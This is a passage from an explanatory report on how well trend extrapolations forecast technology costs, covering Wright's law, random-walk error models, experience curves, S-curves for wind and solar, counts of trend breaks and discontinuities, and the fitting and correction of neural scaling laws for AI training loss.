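| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright's law |
| Moore's law | Time | Close, but slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard's law | Production in the current year | Worse at short distances |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's model | Current production and earlier cumulative production | Worse far ahead |
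| Nordhaus's model | Time and cumulative production | Dropped for large, inconsistent errors |

The cost series covered 10 to 39 years each and gave 37,745 errors for the five remaining formulas. For all five, the typical error grew with forecast distance τ at nearly the same pace. Taking the middle of their range and measuring the error in powers of ten,

√|error| ≈ 0.175 + 0.026·τ

The typical forecast was therefore off by a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and about 3 twenty years ahead.

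Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Wright's law and Moore's law were almost equally accurate, but production of most of the technologies grew steadily, so this is weak evidence about which law would do better if production suddenly sped up or stalled.

### Why shocks accumulate

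Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line through scattered points and assumed that each year's departure from the line was temporary. If a shortage pushes the price 20% above the line, the forecast for the next year is still on the line. This was a problem for their solar forecast, because the cost of solar electricity had risen shortly before their data ended in 2009. Their forecast for the following year was therefore far below the last observed cost.

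Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

ln p_t = ln p_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here p_t is the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n_t is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's yearly volatility. In this model, the cost has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line after a shock, so a shock that raises the cost by 20% also raises every later forecast by 20%.

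The two models imply different errors for long forecasts. If the data scatter around a fixed line, a forecaster who knew that line could predict 20 years ahead as accurately as one year ahead, because each forecast would miss only by a single year's scatter. With a random walk, 20 years of shocks add up, so the error grows with the length of the forecast even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

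### The size of the error

A forecaster has to estimate the drift from past data. The estimate, written μ̂, is the average of the last m yearly changes. Starting from the latest cost, the forecast for τ years ahead is

ln p_t + μ̂·τ

while the actual value will be

ln p_t + μ·τ + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ))

Subtracting the forecast from the actual value gives the error:

error = τ·(μ − μ̂) + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ))

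The second part is the sum of the future shocks. If they are independent, their variances add, which gives τ·K². The first part comes from a badly estimated slope. An average of m changes, each with variance K², has variance K²/m, and multiplying the mistake by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past shocks cause the slope error and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and

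variance = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, so more past data can't reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the slope, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when τ = m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, most of the expected error comes from the slope estimate.

### Ten years of transistor prices

Transistor prices show how much the length of the record matters. Farmer and Lafond's data cover 38 years, or 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. The ten-year forecast is a fall in price by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The table compares a forecaster who uses the whole record with one who estimates the same drift and volatility from only five yearly changes.

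| | 37 past changes | 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| τ + τ²/m | 12.7 | 30 |
| Share of variance from the slope | 21% | 67% |
| One standard deviation, in logarithms | 0.86 | 1.31 |
| The same, as a factor either way | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Range for the fall in price | 63-fold to 349-fold | 40-fold to 552-fold |

About two thirds of outcomes should be within one standard deviation. With either record, a forecaster could be confident that the price would fall a great deal, but a company planning a product around a particular price could still be badly wrong.

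These bands are too narrow because they treat the volatility as known and ignore autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. Five changes are too few to measure volatility well. Farmer and Lafond show that this uncertainty multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of changes. For five changes, the factor is 2.

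They also found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile. Across their data,

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76·|μ|

A technology with a drift of −0.05 would have a volatility of about 0.06, and one with a drift of −0.50 would have a volatility of 0.40. With 37 past changes, their ten-year forecast bands would be factors of about 1.2 and 4.2. Transistor prices were steadier than this relation predicts. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect faster-improving technologies to be more volatile. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

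### How well the formula predicted actual errors

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. It was reasonable to study only technologies that improve, but they judged improvement from each complete series, including the years they then "forecast". A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. This selection probably makes improvement look more dependable than it was.

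Farmer and Lafond fitted the model to only five yearly changes at a time, so that even short series could produce forecasts. The 53 remaining series yielded 8,212 forecasts, and the main test used the 6,391 made for 20 years ahead or less. Long series dominate these totals because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length. The 79-year series for American milk accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212, while a nine-year series for a chemical accounts for six. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not qualitatively change the results.

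The simple formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones. Autocorrelation could account for the gap. If a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, shocks reinforce one another instead of partly cancelling. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each yearly change include part of the previous shock:

yearly change = μ + v_t + θ·v_(t−1)

A positive θ multiplies the variance of a long-range forecast by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ at 0.63, the value that best matched the actual errors, the variance nearly doubles. In the transistor example, the ten-year band widens from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 3.2 with the full record, and from 3.7 to 5.5 with five changes.

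With this adjustment, predicted and actual errors agreed closely for forecasts three to 20 years ahead. For forecasts one and two years ahead, actual errors were somewhat larger than predicted, but by an amount that chance could explain. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of more extreme misses than the model allows. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

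Many of the forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent, and ordinary significance tests would overstate the evidence. The researchers instead simulated many datasets with the same lengths and volatilities, ran the same hindcasts on them, and compared the real errors with the range of errors in the simulations.

The match is close partly because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to produce it. Still, a single value had to fit 20 forecast distances at once, and there might have been no value that did. A more serious problem is that the individual series give an average θ of only about 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. They point out that short series give poor estimates of θ, which could explain the low average. The drift may also sometimes change, which their model does not allow.

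Another of their tests is evidence against frequent changes in drift. Forecast errors fell as the record grew from four yearly changes to 16, about as much as they would with constant drift. If drift often changed, old data would mislead, and a short record would give better forecasts than a long one. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for records longer than 16 yearly changes.

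A tested error formula is useful mainly because it gives probabilities. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Experience curves on 51 products

Lafond and colleagues repeated the test with experience curves, relating each year's change in cost to that year's growth in cumulative production. They used the same 53 technologies except DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric cookers, whose production was not growing.

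Let X be the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, and σ the volatility that remains after allowing for it. The variance of the error is then

σ²·(τ + (sum of future X)²/(sum of past X²))

If production grows at a constant rate throughout, this reduces to the earlier formula. If it grows twice as fast in the future as in the past, the second term becomes four times as large. Forecasting a production boom means extrapolating further along the curve, so a mistake in the exponent causes a larger error in the forecast.

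The experience curves forecast only slightly better than a time trend, and mainly at the longest time horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. This is disappointing because the researchers gave the experience curves the actual future production figures, which the time trend didn't need. When one method was too optimistic about a technology, the other usually was too.

Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much each industry had produced before its data began. This correction is very large for slow-growing products, and it contributes to an implied learning rate of 83% for milk, which is hard to take literally.

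### Comparison with experts

The usual alternative to extrapolating a trend is to ask experts. Farmer and Lafond warn that experts may copy one another or have a stake in the answer, and that their accuracy is hard to check. Experts have erred in both directions. Their forecasts of nuclear costs were too low for decades, while *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many published projections for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic.

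In 2021 Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts of energy technology costs with forecasts from models. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that projections from experience curves did better than the experts, and that experts are especially poor at forecasting the costs of new technologies. Experience curves are also least useful for new technologies, because there is little production data to fit them to.

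Sievert and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, then used the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. In tests on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. The result is encouraging, but it covers only three technologies, all successful enough to have a cost history, and a wide range can overlap the actual costs and still be of little use to a planner.

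Farmer and Lafond recommend using extrapolation alongside expert forecasts, not in place of them. Experts can take account of a new regulation or a planned factory, which an extrapolation cannot.

### S-curves for wind and solar power

Forecasters also extrapolate how widely people will use a technology, usually with S-curves. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues tested several methods on data up to 2015. The table shows the shares of world electricity that each method projected for 2023.

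| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic S-curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| PROLONG, their own model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

After eight years, the exponential forecast for solar was more than twice the actual share, and the logistic forecast was less than a third of it. Government policy makes it even harder to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from early data. In many countries growth slows and then speeds up again after a change in subsidies or market rules. Fitting a logistic curve during the slowdown treats it as the start of saturation.

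PROLONG relies on some countries adopting a technology earlier than others. Jakhmola and colleagues simulated 13,000 artificial worlds, each with 150 countries whose use of the technology grows in one or two waves. They trained a machine-learning model to predict worldwide growth from incomplete national records, then applied it to real records. PROLONG also did better than the simpler methods on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones. But the researchers designed it after these outcomes were known, and for each technology they kept the version that performed best. Its accuracy in these tests on past data therefore probably overstates how well it will forecast.

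*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) found that rapid acceleration typically ended when wind or solar supplied only about 3% of a country's electricity. Growth then continued for long periods, unevenly but at a roughly steady rate of around 0.7 percentage points a year. In tests on past data, measures of these phases predicted growth better than fitted S-curves or the latest yearly trend.

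Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, is more optimistic about S-curves. Wagenvoort collected 1,362 series and narrowed them to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. An S-curve that slows down more gradually than the logistic fitted most of them well. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual ceiling were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. The task was easier than a real forecast because Wagenvoort set the shape of the curve using the complete histories and included only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. Someone watching a new technology does not know whether it is at 5% of its ceiling or 50%. Wagenvoort's own estimate for solar power today runs from 0.3% to 14% of its ceiling.

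The two groups' forecasts for 2050 are far apart. Wagenvoort's median for solar is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 470, while PROLONG's median is 21% of world electricity. If world generation doubled from its 2024 level of 31 petawatt-hours, 21% would be about 13 petawatt-hours, a sixth of Wagenvoort's figure. PROLONG's forecast for wind is higher than Wagenvoort's. Its share for onshore wind alone would be about 16 petawatt-hours under the same assumption, while Wagenvoort's median for wind is about 5. Both methods did well on past data, so that success is not enough to choose between their forecasts.

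### Which technologies enter the samples

All of these tests depend on data that someone happened to collect. Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find that met a few basic conditions. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is likely to have "a strong sample bias". Most of their series came from published experience curves, and researchers have more reason to publish a curve when costs fall neatly.

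The sample is also narrow for its size. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those series stop just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of raw materials for many plastics and would have been a hard test for any extrapolation. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 points, so they provide few independent tests of 20-year forecasts.

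The hindcasts include almost no failed technologies. Nagy and colleagues required ten years of cost and production data, which don't exist for a product abandoned after three years. The hindcasts therefore measure how far extrapolations miss when an industry keeps making a product, but not the risk that production stops.

The researchers have replies to some of these criticisms. Nagy and colleagues argue that pooling many independent datasets helps make their flaws random rather than systematic. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test 10,000 times on random halves of their sample, and the errors grew in the same way as forecasts reached further ahead. Wagenvoort got similar results from a less heavily filtered set of 154 technologies. These checks show that the findings don't depend on a few series, but a random half of a sample still leaves out whatever the full sample leaves out.

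Farmer and Lafond also argue that better data would reveal more predictability. Their records contain measurement errors, and changes in the quality of some products, such as televisions, add noise to the unit costs. Poor data therefore make extrapolation look less accurate than it is, while the absence of failed technologies from the data makes it look more accurate. None of these studies measures which effect is larger.

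## How often trends slow, speed up or jump

Errors in hindcasts combine ordinary scatter with the effect of trend breaks, so on their own they don't show how often breaks happen or in which direction. Several groups have counted breaks, and their estimates range from about a quarter of technologies to five in six. Much of that spread comes from how they chose the technologies and defined a break.

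### How a breakpoint test works

Smith, Wei and Sohn (2015), in *Retrospective North American CFL Experience Curve Analysis and Correlation to Deployment Programs*, tested whether the learning rate of compact fluorescent lamps had changed between 1990 and 2007. They fitted an experience curve that can bend:

ln price = β₀ + β₁·ln x + β₂·(ln x − C)₊

Here x is cumulative production and C is the change point. The last term is zero until ln x reaches C and then increases with ln x, so the slope is β₁ before the change and β₁ + β₂ after it. For any given C, ordinary regression estimates the three coefficients. The analyst tries many values of C, discards those where β₂ could plausibly be zero, and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. Fitting a second bend requires one more term and a search over pairs of change points.

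Adding bends always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a penalty for them. Smith and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower is better, and only differences between models matter.

| Model | AIC, world | AIC, North America |
|---|---|---|
| No bend | −46.9 | −19.5 |
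| One bend | −89.4 | −63.3 |
| Two bends | −89.0 | −90.1 |

The learning rate clearly changed at least once in both the worldwide and North American series. Worldwide, it rose from 21% to 51% in 1998. In North America, it rose from 22% to 79% that year, then fell to −1% after 2005, meaning prices stopped falling.

The world data barely distinguish one bend from two. An AIC gap of 0.4 means the two-bend model has 82% as much support as the one-bend model (e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82). But the choice greatly affects a forecast. Two more doublings of production would cut the price by 76% if learning continued at 51%, but would leave it unchanged if prices had levelled off as they did in North America.

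Other tests search more widely. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026), a study of car registrations in New Zealand, uses a method that Bai and Perron published in 1998. It compares every way of dividing a series into segments of at least a minimum length, in this case ten months. The minimum prevents the method from fitting a separate segment to every short-term fluctuation, but it also hides recent changes, which a forecaster would most like to know about. In an 18-year series with at least five yearly points per segment, a break can fall in only nine places, and the test cannot find a new trend that has produced four points or fewer.

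### False breaks and missed breaks

Searching the data for a break date makes a false break more likely, because the analyst in effect runs many tests and reports the most striking result. For one coefficient, the usual test statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level if the date was chosen in advance, but about 8.85 if the analyst found the date by searching. *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) uses the higher threshold. An analyst who spots a kink on a chart and then applies the lower one will report too many breaks.

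The same study tested whether the correlation between Irish data-centre electricity use and GDP changed around the start of 2021. The test statistic peaked in the suspected quarter but reached only 2.68, so either the correlation had not changed or the series of 39 observations was too short to show it.

Accumulating shocks make both errors worse. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year typically has a yearly volatility K of about 0.096. The average changes over two successive five-year periods then differ by a typical amount of

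K·√(2/5) ≈ 0.06

Cost could easily fall by 7% a year in one period and 13% a year in the next without any change in the underlying trend. Real changes are correspondingly hard to find. To have an even chance of detecting a change of size Δ in the yearly rate, an analyst who already knows its date needs about

m = 2·(1.96·K/Δ)²

years of data on each side. If the pace halves from 10% to 5% a year, m is about 28. If the analyst has to search for the date, it is roughly 65. None of the 62 cost series that Nagy and colleagues used was longer than 39 years.

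A close fit to a very short series can be misleading. Smith and colleagues re-examined an earlier lamp study that reported a learning rate of about 21% from prices for only four years (1992, 1993, 1994 and 1998). The first three points alone gave nearly 37%, with an almost perfect fit. Four points are too few to tell whether learning had slowed or the last price was unusual.

The timing of the data can also make a trend appear to break. If a chart holds each record score flat until the next release, more frequent releases can make progress seem faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* applies a breakpoint test to AI models and checks for this problem.

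### Energy technologies that bent

A report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, examined eight energy technologies. Learning sped up in five of them: compact fluorescent lamps, general fluorescent lighting, installed solar panels, and two kinds of ballast, the device that regulates the current in a fluorescent lamp. Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017) later published the study in a journal under the same title, reporting faster learning in five of six technologies. The five were the same, so the share rose from 63% to 83% only because the total fell from eight to six.

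The researchers wanted to relate government support to learning rates, and all five technologies had a history of such support, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often technologies in general speed up. The five are also not independent, since four belong to fluorescent lighting. Smith and colleagues note that ballasts made up 90% of a compact fluorescent lamp's manufacturing cost in the late 1980s, so cheaper ballasts would have changed the slope of the lamp's cost curve too.

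Lamp prices may also have fallen for reasons other than learning. In 2001 the European Union imposed steep tariffs on Asian manufacturers, who turned to North America, where competition reduced profit margins. The study counts these lamps as a case of faster learning, but their North American price later stopped falling.

In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared rates across three phases of growth. Deployment is erratic in the formative phase, speeds up in the accelerating phase, and then settles into steady growth. Each series covers one technology, either worldwide or in one country or region.

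| Change of phase | Series with faster learning per doubling | Series with faster cost reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Formative to accelerating | 35 of 49 | 25 of 51 |
| Accelerating to steady | 10 of 17 | 6 of 19 |

The two columns can disagree because growth in production may slow while learning speeds up. Suppose the learning rate rises from 15% to 20% while growth in cumulative production slows from 40% to 20% a year. Wright's law would show this as a speed-up, but a time trend would show a slowdown, because the annual fall in cost shrinks from 7.6% to 5.7%.

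These figures compare rates between phases and do not count detected breaks. Any noisy series will show different rates in two periods, and about half of the changes will be increases by chance, so 25 of 51 is about what chance would produce. The 35 of 49 is harder to attribute to chance, although 32 of those series are national and may reflect the same worldwide improvements. Among the 17 global series, learning sped up in 14.

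Wang and colleagues also searched for breakpoints directly, allowing segments as short as three data points in one version and five in another. Two points determine a line, so a three-point segment leaves only one point for estimating the noise.

### Steps and waits

Progress in a single product line often stalls for a time and then jumps. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) recorded the best commercial product each year for 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries, giving 804 technology-years of data. Their Step And Wait model estimates the size and timing of each technology's next improvement from its own history and the histories of the others.

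Sood and colleagues count any improvement as a step, "however small", so a step is not a trend break. Steps in incandescent lighting came an average of almost 20 years apart, and each raised efficiency by about 12%. Steps in magnetic storage came an average of 15 months apart, with a gain of about 42% each. Incandescent lighting improved again after several long flat stretches, so a flat stretch alone does not show that a trend has ended.

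The waits between jumps in progress matter for short forecasts. When Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data, their model had a median error of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for an exponential trend and 0.24 for assuming no further progress. Many technologies barely improved in that period because five years is not much longer than the typical wait in their data. The result therefore does not carry over to forecasts of several decades.

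The study also tested whether Moore's law and Kryder's law apply outside the products they are known for. Neither law held for all the technologies in any of the six markets. The 18-month version of Moore's law implies growth of 0.46 a year in logarithms, and Kryder's law implies 0.64. Only optical fibre, at 0.44, and wireless, at 0.60, came close to either.

However, Moore's own two-year doubling implies a rate of only 0.35, and all three data-transfer technologies grew faster than that. Batteries can also improve at a different rate from chips without breaking their own trend. Sood and colleagues show that forecasters should not apply one technology's rate to another, but they do not count how often a technology departs from its own trend.

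### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated in 2020, looked for occasions when a technology leapt far ahead of its trend. It measures a jump by the years of normal progress that arrived early:

size of jump = (new value − last value)/past yearly progress − years elapsed

If a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, the jump is 200/2 − 5, or 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

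AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps across 20 of them. Only 14 jumps, in 12 trends, were both large and robust. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, and it describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

Slow trends can also meet the ten-year threshold with a much smaller jump. Ten years of progress is a gain of about 10% for a technology that improves by 1% a year, but a 32-fold gain for one that doubles every two years. If chip density had risen tenfold overnight in the 1980s, the increase would not have counted.

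Some jumps appear or disappear depending on which curve the analyst extends. The tonnage of British warships shows eleven jumps against linear or exponential trends but none against a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards a fixed date. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Nuclear weapons are a much clearer case. Explosives went from about half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

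A jump can also come from steady progress that reaches a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years but could not cross the Atlantic without stopping. When their range became long enough in 1919, they immediately crossed about four times as fast as the fastest ships. Grace suggests that someone watching both speed and range could have foreseen the similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew.

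After other jumps, progress continued at a new rate. The highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Progress can also stall after a jump, as it did with the pyramids. Egyptian builders raised the record height from about 13 metres to 146.5 in roughly a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. AI Impacts counts the rise as a jump but has no category for the stall that followed.

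Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in features such as size or height, which are only part of what makes a product useful. Six measures closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, had two jumps in total, neither large. Among the AI trends, chess ratings had no jump of ten years from 1984 to 2018. Image recognition also had no such jump when the neural network AlexNet won a leading competition in 2012, although that trend had only two earlier years of data.

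*A prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. The author judged that 19 had a discontinuity (12 of them "big"), 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. The sample is better than AI Impacts' for estimating a general rate, but the measurement is worse, because the author mostly relied on personal judgement after reading each technology's Wikipedia entry. In the comments, a member of the AI Impacts project noted that the two studies shared eight subjects. The essay rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

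### Why famous laws are a biased sample

The histories of Moore's law and Kryder's law can't be used to estimate how often trends break, because people name a trend only after it has held for a while. Suppose 1,000 trends each have a 5% chance of breaking every year. After 20 years, about 358 would remain unbroken, and someone might call those laws. None of these laws would have broken so far, but only because the 642 trends that did break were left out. About 64% of the laws would then break over the next 20 years.

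Trends are sometimes called Moore's law just because they plot as a straight line. Sood and colleagues quote Moore's remark that his law had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that "when plotted on semi-log paper approximates a straight line". Technologies with less regular trends don't get such a name. According to Our World in Data, most technologies, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, do not follow Wright's law. Farmer and Lafond found no significant improvement in 13 of the 66 technologies they studied.

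The bias probably reverses after a law is named. People tend to notice a trend when it is unusually fast, and part of that speed may be luck or a temporary boom. Kryder's law became famous in 2005, at the end of the period when hard disks improved fastest. Counting only what happened after laws were named would therefore exaggerate how often technologies slow down.

Choosing technologies by how their histories ended causes a similar problem. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves to 120 mature technologies. Counting these as 120 slowdowns would overstate how often trends slow, because a technology has to slow down before anyone classes it as mature. Adoption can also level off while cost and performance keep improving.

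### The counts together

| Source | Sample | What it counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-Constant Learning Rates* | 8 energy technologies | Bends towards faster learning | 5 | All had government support |
| Wei and colleagues | 6 energy technologies | The same | The same 5 | Fewer technologies that did not bend |
| Wang and colleagues | 49 series, then 17 | Faster learning in the next phase | 35, then 10 | Compares phases, not detected breaks |
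| Wang and colleagues | 51 series, then 19 | Faster yearly cost reduction in the next phase | 25, then 6 | The same |
| Sood and colleagues | 25 technologies | Any improvement in the best product | No count of trend breaks | Steps are ordinary progress |
| AI Impacts | 38 trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | 88, in 20 trends | Chose trends likely to jump |
| AI Impacts | 38 trends | Large, robust jumps | 14, in 12 trends | The same |
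| *A prior for technological discontinuities* | 50 technologies | Discontinuities | 19, and 13 possible | One person's judgement |

The Berkeley researchers, AI Impacts and the Wikipedia-based essay counted only upward breaks, by design. Only Wang and colleagues' comparison could detect slowdowns as readily as speed-ups. Across its two changes of phase combined, learning per doubling sped up in 45 of 66 comparisons, while yearly cost reduction sped up in 31 of 70.

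These results cannot be averaged into one rate because they count different things (bends, differences between phases, jumps) in samples that sometimes overlap and sometimes are biased toward particular outcomes. They also cover very different lengths of time, and a technology has more chances to break in a thousand years than in 18. For example, in the Wikipedia-based essay, technologies with a big discontinuity had their first one an average of 1,055 years after the technology was first mentioned. Leaving out printing and counting from no earlier than 1750 reduced that average to 88 years, which raises the implied yearly rate about twelvefold.

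## How AI training loss falls with scale, and how the fitted laws were corrected

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula for how an AI model's errors shrink as developers enlarge the model, its training data or the computation used in training. Like Wright's law, it is conditional. AI researchers can study it by experiment, training hundreds of small models and varying each input separately, whereas nobody can rerun the history of solar panels with half the production. Even so, the first widely used law led developers to build models of the wrong size for about two years.

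### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. If a model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, its training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6·N·D

because each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

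Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. The usual formula for it comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The floor, E, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because no model can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data.

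Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give the constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

The floor makes up 92% of the total. Nobody has measured it directly, and its value depends on the fit.

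### Splitting a compute budget

With a fixed budget, doubling the model's size means halving its data. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At the best split, then, a 1% larger model and 1% more data would reduce the loss equally. Solving for N gives

N ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α + β)

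and D grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and data should grow at the same rate. The excess loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the constants above, that exponent is −0.178, so ten times more compute removes about a third of the excess.

Near the optimum, the predicted loss changes little as training compute shifts between model size and data. Halving Chinchilla's size and doubling its data would raise the predicted loss by only about 0.005. Developers often accept that penalty because a model half the size costs about half as much to run. This flatness also makes the best split hard to locate, since small errors in the measured losses can move the estimated optimum a long way.

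### The first law and its reversal

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed straight lines on logarithmic axes over more than six orders of magnitude. Their formulas had no floor. For model size, the formula was

L = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant, so each doubling of N cuts the loss by about 5%. They saw no bend at the upper end but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

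Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later put the exponent near 0.5. The table shows what each exponent implies for a developer with 100 times more compute.

| | Exponent of 0.73 | Exponent of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | × 29 | × 10 |
| Training tokens | × 3.5 | × 10 |
| Tokens per parameter | Falls to about an eighth | Unchanged |

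Developers followed the first column. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent in three ways. They got 0.50 by taking the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute. They got 0.49 by training models of various sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and fitting a parabola to find the best size for each budget. Fitting the full formula to all the final losses gave 0.46.

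They then tested the result by training Chinchilla with the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. That budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine in their parabola experiment. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. The formula above gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Although that difference is small, a model with the best split could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

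### A fit that stopped too early

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to replicate the estimate of 0.46. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 245 training runs from a published chart. They read each run's size and compute from the position of a dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. They dropped five outliers that had very little training data for their size, then refitted the formula.

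| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants were inconsistent with how they had trained their own model, Chinchilla, which used 20 tokens per parameter. Their objective function, the measure of error that a fitting program tries to reduce, averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. This made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before finding the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake.

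It also produced a narrow confidence interval for the exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The correction strengthened the main finding of Hoffmann and colleagues, because the refit agrees with their other two methods. But the two sets of constants give incompatible long-range forecasts of loss. With about 50 times Chinchilla's compute, the original constants predict a loss lower than the refitted formula gives for any amount of compute.

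### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the gap between 0.73 and 0.5 mainly on how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the step size, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. (Machine-learning researchers call the step size the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the learning rate of an experience curve.) Two later studies found that the schedule mattered little.

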